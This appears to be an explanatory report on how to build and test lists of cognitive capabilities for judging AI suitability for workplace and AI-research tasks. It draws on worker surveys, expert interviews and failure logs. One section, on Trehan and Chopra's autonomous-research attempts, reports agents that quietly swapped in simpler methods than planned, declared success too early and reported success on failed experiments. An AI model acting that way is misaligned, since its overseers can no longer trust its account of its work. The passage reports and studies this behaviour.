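The mismatch counts against the claim that models have their own patterns of strengths and weaknesses on the two entries. Readers can work out each model's score for judging totals in the table from its score for finding details, so charting both scores would add nothing to a comparison of these three models.

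A mismatch like the one Hou and colleagues found is more damaging to an entry. If tests of "working memory" predict each other no better than they predict unrelated tests, their average shouldn't count as a measure of one ability in those models. The tests may be at fault rather than the concept, but the evaluator would need better tests before using the entry in a profile.

Agreement between a list and the factors would not prove the list right either. Researchers name factors after looking at the tests, so someone who already has a list in mind may too easily see its entries in the factors.

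A stricter check compares forecasts that use the list with simpler ones on new items. An evaluator could take 200 travel claims that a model has processed, rate each one for overall difficulty and for how much estimating it requires, and use half of them to build two forecasts of the model's errors on the rest. One forecast would use only the difficulty ratings and the other would use both. If adding the estimating ratings didn't improve the forecast, the list's entry for estimating wouldn't help predict that model's mistakes, though estimating might still be part of what clerks do.

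## Asking workers which capabilities their tasks need

Judging whether an AI system suits a job requires knowing which capabilities the job's tasks rely on, and how heavily. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues asked employees about this and combined their answers with the test results of six AI systems.

### Judging the work instead of the AI

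Researchers who study AI and jobs often ask people whether AI could do a given task. Prunty and colleagues think this is the wrong question for someone who does the task. A clerk who has reviewed travel claims for ten years knows the work but may have little idea how a language model would handle it. Models fail in ways people do not expect, and next year's model may fail differently. It is safer to ask the clerk only what the task requires. Those requirements change more slowly than AI does, so researchers can reuse the answers when a new system appears.

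Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) divided the judgements similarly in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. In their study, 1,500 US workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over their own tasks, while 52 AI experts rated how much of each task AI could do. The experts agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54. This supports half of the argument, since judging AI is evidently hard even for specialists. It doesn't show that workers can name the capabilities their tasks need, because they were not asked to.

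### A hundred points for a robot helper

Prunty and colleagues drew up a list of 18 capabilities from research on human cognition. The list includes planning, working memory, language and object permanence (the understanding that people and things still exist when out of sight). They recruited 125 people through companies and 414 through Prolific, a website for finding research participants.

Each participant chose the five activities that mattered most in their job from a list of 18 that included checking, communicating and analysing data. They then read a definition and examples of every capability and took a quiz on the definitions. Finally, for each of their five activities, they imagined equipping a robot helper, picked the five capabilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those capabilities.

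The researchers kept 410 of the 539 responses. They removed 59 that were incomplete, 66 from people who scored below half on the quiz, and 4 from people who spent less than ten minutes on a questionnaire designed to take about thirty.

The importance weight of a capability is the average number of points it received for an activity, counting zero for anyone who did not choose it. If ten clerks rate the activity of checking and eight give language 25 points each, its weight is 20, while object permanence gets a weight of 2.5 if only one clerk gives it 25 points. A drawback of the five-choice limit is that a capability all ten clerks consider the sixth most important gets a weight of zero.

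Workers gave the most points to planning, language, working memory, knowledge of facts and memory for learned skills in nearly every activity. Occupations differed mainly in the capabilities that received fewer points. For instance, warehouse workers gave spatial reasoning 2.1 points more than average, and people in hospitality, sales and client care gave theory of mind 1.7 points more. The similarity across occupations may come partly from the list of capabilities, since it is hard to think of a job that needs no planning or knowledge.

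The researchers also held structured interviews with experienced employees, who rated how important all 18 capabilities were for their role overall and for three of its main duties. One senior customer service employee rated them for informing customers about their rights, helping with applications and documenting conversations. Rating every capability removes the limit of five, and "helping with applications" is more specific than "communicating". But each interview reflects one person's view, and people can rate a named capability without recalling a time they used it.

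### Workers or trained analysts?

For the US Department of Labor's occupational database, workers rate the tasks in their jobs because they know their daily duties best. *O*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities* (Burgoyne and Reeder, 2025) explains that eight trained analysts rate the 52 abilities for each occupation, because they probably understand the definitions better than workers do. There is also some concern that workers inflate their ratings to influence decisions about pay and training.

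According to *The O*NET content model* (Handel, 2016), questions about abilities proved too abstract for workers, and analysts took over answering the skills questionnaire in 2008 for similar reasons. In early trials, people had found the vocabulary difficult and struggled to relate the concepts to their own jobs.

Prunty and colleagues used plainer definitions, such as "Remembering previous events" for episodic memory. Even so, about one in seven people who completed the questionnaire failed the quiz on the definitions. Passing it shows only that someone can recognise a definition, which is easier than noticing the capability in their own work.

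Analysts, by contrast, rate occupations from written information, so they may miss things that no job description mentions, such as a clerk's habit of noticing expensive hotels. Their ratings are very consistent, but that may be partly because they share the same training and can see an occupation's earlier average ratings when they rate it again. A sensible compromise would be to have workers describe recent pieces of work in detail and analysts rate the capabilities involved.

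### From 18 capabilities to eight

To profile AI systems on the same capabilities, Prunty and colleagues needed to know what each test item demands. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate about 19,500 items from 22 benchmarks, using rubrics like those of ADeLe. (Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the systems they later tested, which is a reason to want human ratings as well.)

The raters' scores were almost unrelated for two capabilities. The rank correlation was 0.09 for attention and inhibitory control, and −0.03 for prospective memory (remembering to do what you had planned). The researchers dropped both capabilities. The correlations for the other 16 ranged from 0.38 to 0.81.

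Raters' scores can be close even when their correlation is low. Their ratings of the two dropped capabilities were within one level of each other on 79% and 82% of items, compared with 74% and 77% for cognitive flexibility and working memory, which stayed in the list. If most items demand about the same amount of attention, two raters can give similar ratings and still disagree about which items demand slightly more.

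The analysts' ratings of occupations show the same thing. Burgoyne and Reeder report that selective attention has the lowest reliability of all 52 abilities, at 0.62 for importance, compared with a median of 0.93. Its reliability is low because jobs differ less in how much they need it, and the typical error in its ratings is no larger than for most other abilities. The database still includes selective attention.

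Dropping the two capabilities made sense for estimating scores, because the researchers had no consistent demand levels to base the scores on. But workers had given the two capabilities together about 7 of every 100 points, so dropping them doesn't show that they are unimportant.

The researchers then merged capabilities that tended to occur in the same items, which left eight.

| Final capability | What it combines |
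|---|---|
| Semantic memory | Unchanged (memory for facts) |
| Episodic memory | Unchanged (memory for events) |
| Language | Unchanged |
| Object permanence | Unchanged |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind; emotion perception and empathy |
| Instrumental reasoning | Causal reasoning; functional perception (seeing what role a thing or person could play in reaching a goal) |
| Information integration and control | Working memory; cognitive flexibility; metacognition; perception and pattern recognition |
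| Action planning and simulation | Planning; procedural memory; mental simulation; spatial reasoning and navigation |

Prunty and colleagues note that conceptually distinct capabilities may occur together. Items that require both planning and spatial reasoning can't separate the two, but other tests could. For example, scheduling five meetings takes planning but hardly any spatial reasoning.

The merging also discards some of what the workers said, since they weighted planning and spatial reasoning separately. Each AI system has a single score for both, so its result is the same whether a warehouse job needs mostly planning or mostly spatial reasoning.

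### Did the two samples agree?

Prunty and colleagues compared the weights from the company and online samples. The two samples largely agreed on which capabilities mattered for a given activity, with an average correlation of 0.80. They agreed less on which activities needed a given capability, where correlations averaged 0.52 and varied widely.

| Capability | Correlation between the samples across activities |
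|---|---|
| Emotion perception and empathy | 0.96 |
| Language | 0.94 |
| Planning | 0.83 |
| Object permanence | 0.48 |
| Spatial reasoning and navigation | 0.00 |
| Causal reasoning | −0.07 |
| Functional perception | −0.19 |

The researchers also report cosine similarity, which makes the samples look more alike. It averaged 0.91 for activities and 0.85 for capabilities. However, cosine similarity tends to be high for any two sets of positive numbers. For functional perception, it was 0.68 even though the correlation was negative.

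They attribute most of the disagreement to small numbers, since random halves of the same sample disagreed about as much. This is good evidence that the two kinds of participant did not differ systematically. However, the weights are still uncertain, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them for causal reasoning. The comparison also provides almost no evidence about manual work, because the company sample contained one warehouse worker and nobody from manufacturing, maintenance or repair.

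### Profiles of six AI systems

The six systems were three Google Gemini models and three small or older OpenAI models, all older than the strongest models of December 2026. The researchers tested them mostly on text, without tools, external memory or other scaffolding, so the profiles illustrate the method better than they describe what companies now use.

| Capability | Average of six | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o mini |
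|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | 5.59 | 6.25 | 5.73 |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 4.79 | 4.18 |
| Language | 4.02 | 5.03 | 4.93 |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 4.90 | 2.21 |
| Episodic memory | 3.23 | 2.67 | 2.98 |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 4.25 | 0.03 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 1.44 | 2.05 |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The scores are log-capabilities in the same units as the demand levels, so one more point of capability offsets one more level of demand. The overall height of a profile is meaningful only in comparison with the other five systems. Scores above 5 are extrapolations, because no item in the final set demanded more than level 4 of any capability.

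The profiles have broadly similar shapes, with some large exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o mini score almost the same on language but differ by more than four levels on action planning. An evaluator who looked only at the common shape would miss this main difference between the two models.

### Compensation and weakest links

Most test items require several capabilities, so the researchers needed a rule for combining them. They first calculated a margin for each capability by subtracting the item's demand level from the system's log-capability. For example, if a system has log-capabilities of 4 for language and 1 for planning, and an item demands level 2 of both, the margins are 2 for language and −1 for planning.

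The standard logistic curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then turns the combined margin, z, into a probability of success. The full model also adds an intercept, a constant for every item, which is zero here for simplicity. The prediction depends heavily on how the two margins combine.

| Rule | Combined margin | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5 | 62% |
| Soft minimum | −ln((e^(−2) + e^1) / 2) = −0.36 | 41% |
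| Weakest link | −1 | 27% |

Averaging the margins lets strong language skills fully compensate for weak planning. This might suit a task that a system can do in more than one way, as when a clerk with a poor memory keeps good notes. Under the weakest-link rule, only the lower margin counts. That would suit a task where a system judges totals well but fails because it can't find the hotel bill in the file. Prunty and colleagues used the soft minimum, which lets strengths help but gives more weight to the weakest capability.

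The soft minimum has a setting that moves it towards either of the other two rules. To choose a value, the researchers simulated answers from 20 artificial systems with known profiles and checked how well they could recover those profiles. The recovered scores for information integration and control correlated with the true ones at 0.61 with plain averaging and 0.83 with the chosen setting. But the researchers used the same rule to generate the answers and to analyse them. They acknowledge that the test therefore shows that the method works if the rule is right, but not whether real systems follow the rule.

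The formula averages over all the required capabilities, so an item can look easier just because raters noticed another simple thing it requires. If the item above also required a third capability, on which the system again had a margin of 2, the predicted success would rise from 41% to 50%, even though the item would require more.

### Combining the weights with the profiles

Prunty and colleagues estimate how well a system suits an activity by averaging its log-capabilities, weighted by the importance workers gave each capability. The system in the example would score 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 for an activity with weights of 60 for language and 40 for planning. With the weights reversed, it would score 2.2. These scores are only for comparison and are not probabilities of success.

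Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities, and the order of the systems changed little between activities because the same few capabilities had most of the weight in nearly every one. The weights therefore helped little in choosing between these six systems, but were more useful for distinguishing the activities. Averaged over the six systems, administrative work scored highest, at 3.47, and tool use lowest, at 2.43.

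The scores for tool use are easy to misread. The questionnaire defined tool use as using physical tools or machines, or using one's hands to move or alter objects. Among people in customer service, marketing and human resources, it received the highest AI suitability score of any activity, 3.76. But none of the six systems has hands, and the list contains only cognitive capabilities, so at most the score means that the systems suit the thinking involved in using tools.

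### The puzzle of object permanence

Workers seldom chose object permanence, yet it had the lowest average score across the six AI systems. It was the weakest capability for four of them, but GPT-4o mini did worse on action planning and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on instrumental reasoning.

Prunty and colleagues suggest that workers may depend on the capability without noticing, and research on self-report makes this plausible. A clerk who hands a receipt to a colleague doesn't consciously conclude that the receipt still exists. If they are right, the survey missed the kind of ability that employers can take for granted in people but not in AI.

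But the workers may have been right. When a travel claim arrives as a single file, the clerk can see everything they need, so the task hardly requires object permanence.

The scores may also reflect some other weakness. The systems got 45.8% of the items that require object permanence right, compared with at least 56% for every other capability, so something about those items is hard. Object permanence was also the hardest capability to separate from the rest in the statistical model. On average, its estimate had a correlation of 0.73 with the estimate it was most closely tied to, compared with 0.23 for social cognition. When two estimates are highly correlated, changing one and adjusting the other can fit the answers almost as well. For example, a written story in which someone moves an object while another person is away also tests memory and reasoning about what the absent person knows.

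The scores are therefore a good reason to investigate object permanence, but too weak to establish that AI systems lack it. A researcher could give a system two versions of the same travel claim, one with the hotel receipt in the file and one with a note saying that a colleague has put it in another folder. If the system handles the first correctly but treats the receipt in the second as if it did not exist, a lack of object permanence becomes a much better explanation.

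The weakness would hardly affect a suitability score, even if it ruined every claim with a missing document. If workers gave object permanence 2 points out of 100, raising a system's score on it from 0.3 to 4 would raise its suitability by only 0.07.

### Importance is not demand

Importance weights show how much a capability matters relative to the others, but not how much of it a task demands. Prunty and colleagues consider this the main limitation on the workers' side of the study. Every worker has 100 points to divide among the capabilities, however hard the work is, so language might get 30 points both for writing reminder emails and for negotiating contracts, although negotiating demands far more of it.

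Some evidence suggests that the distinction between importance and level matters little. Handel found an average correlation of 0.92 between the two ratings across 809 occupations, which made one of them nearly redundant. But the respondents rated each ability separately instead of dividing up a fixed number of points. If they rated an ability as not important, the database automatically recorded its level as zero, which pushes the correlation up. The finding also concerns which jobs need more of one ability, whereas a suitability score depends on which of several abilities a single activity needs most.

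Prunty and colleagues would prefer to rate real workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the test items, but most employers have no suitable collection of tasks, and employees couldn't realistically rate every piece of work they do. An office that keeps its old travel claims could at least rate a sample of them. This would rely less on introspection, because the rater would examine the claim itself rather than try to remember how it felt to review it.

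Even perfect demand ratings would describe what a task demands of a person, and an AI system may do the task another way. In the researchers' example, human programmers rely heavily on planning and on memory for learned procedures, while AI systems often succeed by recognising statistical patterns. Tools can also remove a demand. A system that looks up every hotel rate does not need to estimate them, so a low score for estimating would make it seem less suitable than it is.

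Prunty and colleagues did not check their scores against the results of using these systems at work, but they recommend using the scores to decide which activities to try AI on first. It is still unknown whether a pilot in a high-scoring activity is more likely to succeed than one in a low-scoring activity.

### When AI experts did the rating

In two earlier OECD studies, experts judged the AI as well as the task. Kalamova describes both in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*. In July 2022, 12 computer scientists rated how confident they were that AI could carry out 13 tasks from tests that certify workers, including nurses, cosmetologists and product designers. Average confidence ranged from 10% to 92% depending on the task. The experts also differed, with individual averages over all the tasks ranging from 30% to 73%.

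The experts often had to guess what a task involved. One task was to build a 3D model with design software, but the description didn't say whether the object was a cup or a car. The experts were more confident about a manicure (35%), which had a short description, than about a chemical hair treatment (19%), which had a long one. The manicure may be easier for a robot, or its short description may have left out the difficulties.

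In September, the OECD asked the experts about nine of the tasks again, but now one capability at a time. It hoped this would let them think about the technology instead of the details of unfamiliar jobs. The 18 capabilities came from a 2017 framework by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm. For each capability that seemed relevant to a task, the experts rated the current level of AI and the level a person would need to do the task.

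Most of the experts found the categories vague and confusing. The example of basic "natural language generation" was the results of a web crawl, which belong under information retrieval, a separate category. The examples of basic "social and emotional sensing" were detecting objects, light and temperature, none of which involves emotions. Some experts couldn't tell whether to rate AI's general ability or its ability in that task, and many answered "Don't know". For some tasks, the results suggested a different conclusion from the first study's.

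These ratings predate ChatGPT and are now useless for judging what AI can do, which is the problem Prunty and colleagues wanted to avoid. Asking workers would also have solved the problem of unfamiliar jobs, because a cosmetologist knows what a chemical treatment involves. But the categories would still have been unclear, since a nurse would be as puzzled as a computer scientist to find temperature listed under emotional sensing.

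The experts wanted clearer definitions and concrete examples for every level. According to Kalamova, the OECD therefore planned to try the O*NET scales, which give example tasks for some levels. But examples can also cause problems. On the speaking scale, explaining tourist attractions is at level 2, interviewing job applicants is at level 4, and arguing a case before the US Supreme Court is at level 6 out of 7. Handel found that only 0.06% of occupations' average ratings across all such scales were 6.5 or higher, probably because the level 6 examples are so extreme that people avoid the top of the scale.

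For its current indicators, the OECD determines the level that work requires by comparing descriptions of jobs and tasks with the description of each level. Unlike a share of 100 points, a required level can show that a system falls short. But the result still depends on the task description, and someone who reads only "review travel claims for reimbursement" has no reason to choose a high level of estimating.

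## Comparing expert lists with what AI systems did

AI research is a good case for comparing experts' lists with what AI systems later did. In 2024, researchers described what their work requires and what would stop AI from doing it, and AI systems have since taken on a large part of that work. The comparison is complicated because an expert can be wrong about the work, the models, or both. Someone who says "AI won't replace me because it can't plan" is claiming both that the job requires planning and that AI will not learn to plan.

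### Eight researchers on their own work

In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) reports one-hour interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, conducted for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Owen asked them to describe a typical day, then to say which of their tasks AI could or couldn't take over in the next five years, and why. The interviewees also judged two draft tests for AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own). One was to put a more efficient mechanism into an existing language model and measure the effect. The other was to fix a timing error in code that runs on graphics chips.

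The work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Owen divided the first four into eight tasks. Designing an experiment, for example, includes building a first working version, making an existing system more efficient, and debugging.

Six of the eight participants stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, which seemed to take little time. All eight said that coding and debugging took a lot of time. The interviews also revealed work that rarely appears in papers, such as scheduling training jobs, for which one participant kept a large spreadsheet. Only two participants described running experiments as a substantial job with distinct parts, so a different group of eight might not have mentioned it.

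These are tasks, but the obstacles that participants saw for AI are closer to a list of capabilities.

| Obstacle | People who raised it | Of these, expected it to shrink substantially within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 |
| Open-ended planning | 4 | 2 |
| Reasoning over long contexts | 3 | 1 |
| Deep reasoning | 2 | 0 |
| Novelty | 2 | 0 |

Reliability matters because someone has to inspect unreliable work, which can take as much time as the AI saved. Deep reasoning includes working out how one design decision affects other parts of a system. Novelty means tasks unlike anything in a model's training data. Because the questions were open-ended, these counts may understate how many people saw each obstacle. All eight interviewees expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging rather than forming hypotheses or analysing results.

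Six participants predicted that an agent able to do at least one of the two test tasks would substantially affect their work. One estimated that it would save 60% of working time. If the other 40% took as long as before, that researcher's projects would go at most 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast. Owen's shorter account, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, adds that six of the eight participants doubted AI would reach this level in the near future.

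### Five researchers imagine an automated company

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much mental labour, but its computing power for experiments would grow only at the usual rate.

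Most of the five said the main limit would be the time experiments take to run on the available computers. They thought progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, far less than 900 times. Individual estimates ranged from three years of progress in two years to sixty years of progress in three.

Owen's participants mostly named things AI could not do, and only three of them mentioned computing power. Most of the difference from Forethought's results comes from the questions. In Forethought's scenario, the AI had every skill of the people it replaced, so a lack of deep reasoning or novelty could not be an obstacle.

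The scenario does not explain the disagreement about debugging. Six of Owen's participants thought automating debugging would meaningfully speed up research. Forethought's participants estimated that experiments without any bugs would go anywhere from 5% faster to five times as fast. One reason for the low estimates is that people usually find bugs in small trial runs, so large experiments lose little time to them.

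Forethought's participants also disagreed about how much could be gained from choosing experiments better. One thought many researchers already choose very well and noisy results limit how much better anyone could get. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, which would make better choices very valuable. The interviewers read out possible gains from a prepared list if a participant had not raised them, so the answers do not show which ones participants would have come up with on their own.

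Both concerns appear in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a larger study based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Eleven named computing power as a limit. Two said AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad, which is a reason to give a capability list separate entries for generating and judging ideas.

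Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. A list of obstacles based only on the academics' interviews would probably have been longer. One person developed the codes for all 25 interviews, so there is no figure for agreement between coders.

### What desk work adds to interviews

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) later gave a much longer list, compiled from published research and brainstorming. Its more than sixty tasks, in six categories, cover the research workflow of a leading AI company. O*NET is the US occupational database, and its nearest entry includes tasks as broad as analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software".

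Epoch AI's researchers rated how far current AI automates each task. On their scale, 0 means AI adds nothing, 2 means it speeds up parts of the task, 4 means it does most of the task under supervision, and 5 means it needs little or no human involvement. They call the ratings quite subjective and invite corrections.

| | Owen's interviews | Epoch AI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Eight tasks in four areas, plus communication and studying | More than sixty tasks in six categories |
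| What it caught | Which tasks take the most time, and why some resist automation | Work outside experiments, such as keeping AI services running for users |
| Main source of gaps | Who took part | What the researchers read or thought of |
| View of AI | Forecasts for the next five years | Ratings of AI in 2026 |

Epoch AI would like to track the share of tasks that AI has taken over, but this share could be misleading without interview data on how much time each task takes. If AI did 45 of 60 tasks and the other 15 filled half of the working week, the share would be 75%, but researchers would save only half their time.

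The longer list also contains some guesses about AI, because Epoch AI split a task in two if AI would plausibly take over the parts at very different times. This makes the list more useful for tracking automation, but someone with different expectations of AI would have split the same job differently. The list isn't independent of the interviews either. Earlier work inspired its categories, and Epoch AI thanks Owen for feedback, so any similarity between the two lists is only weak evidence that both are right.

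### The record to December 2026

About half of Owen's five-year forecast period has passed, and some of the forecasts already look too cautious. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Only two of Owen's eight participants had expected AI to take over a significant part of the engineering within five years.

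The results in mathematics are even further from what the interviews suggested. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) presents an algorithm for a basic logic problem that is faster than a widely used hypothesis allowed. An internal model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months.

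| Expectation in Owen's interviews | What it is about | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI will take over coding before it takes over creating hypotheses (all eight) | Models | Right |
| AI will mostly assist, with little full automation (six) | Models | Too cautious about coding |
| Deep reasoning and novelty are obstacles that nobody expected to shrink much (two people each) | Models | Wrong in mathematics, unsettled for choosing research directions |
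| Coding and debugging take a lot of researchers' time (all eight) | The work | AI's progress doesn't test this, but time records could |
| Researchers may need to know their code closely to understand their results (two) | The work | Unsettled |

The participants' clearest errors were in underestimating how quickly AI models would take over tasks. They were right about the order, so an evaluator who ignored their dates and used only their division of the work would still have had a reasonable plan for what to test.

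It is harder to tell whether Owen's participants were right about the research work itself. One argued that writing the code for a new kind of experiment is part of understanding it. That can't be true of all research, since researchers now let AI write most of their code, but researchers may still write the most unusual parts themselves. The share of code that AI writes also doesn't show how much time researchers save. If research has sped up only slightly, the participants overestimated how much coding held it back.

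In April 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), people still directed research strategy at the leading laboratories and came up with the novel hypotheses. This fits the order that Owen's participants expected. But a company might keep people in charge because it doesn't yet trust a model, even if the model would choose well.

The participants also expected analysing results to be hard for AI, but that task may be too broad for a single forecast. In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on six kinds of data analysis. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score on open-ended questions, got 95% right when describing data, 53% when estimating causes and effects, and 35% when making predictions. Stronger models were better at finding the relevant variables but still struggled to choose a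 suitable analysis and draw valid conclusions.

Some of the low scores may instead reflect unfamiliarity with the question format. A small Llama model got 5% of the open-ended questions right, but 53% after training on similar ones. It may have learned how to analyse data, the question format, or both. The models tested are also weaker than the best models of December 2026, so the differences between kinds of analysis are more useful than the scores themselves.

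### Proofs and research directions

The proofs are strong evidence that deep reasoning and novelty are not general barriers for AI systems. Nobody had proved these results before, although one of Owen's participants had said that "Most things an AI has done, some human has done". Finding a long proof also takes some judgement about which approaches to pursue or abandon.

Mathematicians had already identified problems worth solving, such as the Riemann hypothesis, so AI systems did not have to. A computer can also check a formal proof, so a system can try many approaches and keep the one that works. Research directions can't be checked this way. Researchers may need months of experiments to find out whether a direction was worth pursuing, and a laboratory can afford only a few large experiments. A system that has one excellent idea for every thousand bad ones could therefore do very well at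 proofs but waste a laboratory's entire budget on bad research directions.

A direct test would have models and experienced researchers choose among the same proposed experiments before anyone has run them. Suppose there are eight sets of 40 proposals, and everyone picks ten from each set. Random picks would have a 25% chance of including the best proposal in any one set, but only about a 3% chance of including it in at least five of the eight. The test needs several sets because, as one researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues argued, most ideas are mediocre and a few matter a great deal.

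Scoring the choices would then require running all 320 experiments, which is practical only if the experiments are small. Forethought's participants warned that some methods fail in small experiments but work in large ones, so the test might not measure skill at recognising such methods.

### Lists built from failures

Another way to make a list is to collect cases in which AI systems failed and sort them. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* for multi-agent systems, in which several language models work together by exchanging messages. With the help of six expert annotators, they studied 150 traces, or records of what the agents wrote and did, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results.

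Human annotators reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.88 after several rounds of refining the definitions. A language model that applied the labels reached 0.77, and agreement was 0.79 on systems that were not used to build the list. The labels therefore seem clear enough to apply to other systems, although people who missed the discussions might agree less.

Other attempts to label agents' failures have been less consistent. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had properly established the information they needed to share, and the experts' agreement score was only 0.398. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several language models the same failed responses along with the correct answers, and the models disagreed about the detailed causes. The models saw only the final responses, which often aren't enough to tell where the work went wrong.

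Failure lists also depend on how the systems were built. The list by Cemri and colleagues includes repeating a step, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that represent different people and keep their own private records. It reports no counterpart to any of those three failures, but it does report others that can arise only with separate people or private information.

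Experts interviewed about human work are unlikely to list "not repeating a step you have just finished", because people take it for granted. An AI agent may repeat a step because it uses earlier messages poorly or because the software never showed it those messages, so the repetition alone doesn't prove that a capability is missing. A software fault doesn't belong in a capability taxonomy, and a tester can check for one by supplying the full history and running the task again.

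### Four attempts at autonomous research

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI agents try to turn four machine learning ideas into research papers. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the planning and evaluation, while Claude Code, a programming agent, wrote and ran the code. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that passed review at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

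Trehan and Chopra identified six recurring problems by observing the attempts. They did not count how often each occurred or report agreement figures. The table's matches between these problems and the obstacles from Owen's interviews are approximate.

| Observed problem | Example | Nearest obstacle in Owen's interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Falling back on training data | Using an outdated command despite instructions | Novelty |
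| Drifting from the plan | Replacing the planned method with a simpler one when training ran slowly | Reliability |
| Losing track of earlier work | Making up new settings instead of using the agreed ones | Reasoning over long contexts |
| Declaring success too early | Calling limited results a "first ever" contribution | Reliability |
| Too little knowledge of the field | Continuing when the comparison system scored 95% below its established level | Novelty, including knowledge that papers leave out |
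| Poor scientific taste | Testing an idea with only one random starting point | Deep reasoning |

The interviews anticipated most of these problems in broad terms, but the failure log adds detail that a tester needs. Few people would think to check whether a finished program still uses the method in the plan if they had only the word "reliability" to go on. One of Owen's participants worried that an agent would report a failure and leave the researcher unsure whether the idea or the agent was at fault. Trehan and Chopra often had the opposite problem, with agents that reported success when the experiment had failed.

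The log contains little information about parts of research that the agents never reached. One agent was supposed to decide what to do after a failed experiment, but it seldom ran because people usually stopped those experiments themselves. The four attempts therefore provide little evidence about whether AI can tell when to give up on an idea. Trehan and Chopra also made the final choice of ideas, after consulting the researchers whose papers had inspired those ideas.

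The agents also didn't have to share a large computing cluster with colleagues. One of the failed ideas was limited to six hours on a single GPU. Participants in Owen's interviews brought up scheduling training jobs and communicating with a team because they did these things every week. A later system that got far enough to need those abilities might fail in ways that don't appear in any earlier log.

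### Experts on the limitations of AI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked experts what prevents current AI from automating most mental work. In October 2025, it published eight limitations based on interviews, a literature review and an internal workshop, rather than on coded records of failures. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* describes them under six headings: tasks whose results are hard to verify, tasks that take people a long time, complex environments, reliability, adaptability, and original insight.

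AISI uses observed failures as examples, such as an experiment in which a Claude model ran a vending machine and did not make a profit. The full report, *Understanding AI Trajectories* by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, also suggests what evidence would bear on each limitation. For instance, an AI system winning an essay prize awarded by judges would show progress on tasks that are hard to verify. This makes the list easier to test than one that only names weaknesses. However, AISI mostly interviewed experts who think that larger language models will be enough to automate most mental work, so it may have missed barriers that sceptics consider fundamental. Its summary gives no figures for how much the experts agreed.

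Two of the limitations suggest different forecasts for mathematics. Most of the experts considered the lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming, so someone in 2025 might have predicted that AI would not soon prove a famous conjecture. But AISI also observed that AI did best where results are easy to check, as in mathematics, so someone else might have predicted that it would. It is easy to conclude that ease of checking mattered more now that the proofs exist, but the list would have been a real forecast only if it had included that judgment in advance.

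### A fair test

A fair test of a capability list would work like this:

1. Publish the list, its definitions and the rule for turning it into forecasts, then leave them unchanged.
2. Collect new tasks from people who have not seen the list.
3. Have raters judge each task's demand levels before any model attempts it.
4. When a new model comes out, estimate its capability profile from separate tests and record a forecast for each task.
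5. Run the model several times on each task and compare the results with the forecasts.

The forecasts also need a baseline for comparison, because even a poor list can look good if most tasks are very easy or very hard. The simplest baseline uses only the model's overall score. Suppose a new model has succeeded at 60% of earlier tasks, and the new set has 100 tasks that require writing code to a plan and 100 that require choosing an experiment. The baseline forecast is 60% for every task, while the forecast based on the list is 80% for the coding tasks and 40% for the experiment-choice tasks.

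To compare the experts' forecasts with what the AI systems did, the researcher can subtract each forecast from the result (1 for a success and 0 for a failure), square the differences and average them. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25.

| Invented result | Error using the overall score | Error using the list |
|---|---|---|
| 85 coding and 35 choosing tasks right | 0.24 | 0.18 |
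| 60 coding and 60 choosing tasks right | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The list improves the forecast with the first result but worsens it with the second, because the list predicts a difference that isn't there. Someone who wrote the definitions after seeing the results could make the list look useful in both cases.

A second comparison should give both forecasts the same information about difficulty, as in the proposed check with 200 travel claims. Adding a list made from desk work and one made from failures would also be useful. If forecasts based on these lists were as good as those based on the interview list, the interviews would have added nothing to the forecasts. The test should also cover models from several developers, because MAESTRO found that different models fail in characteristic ways.

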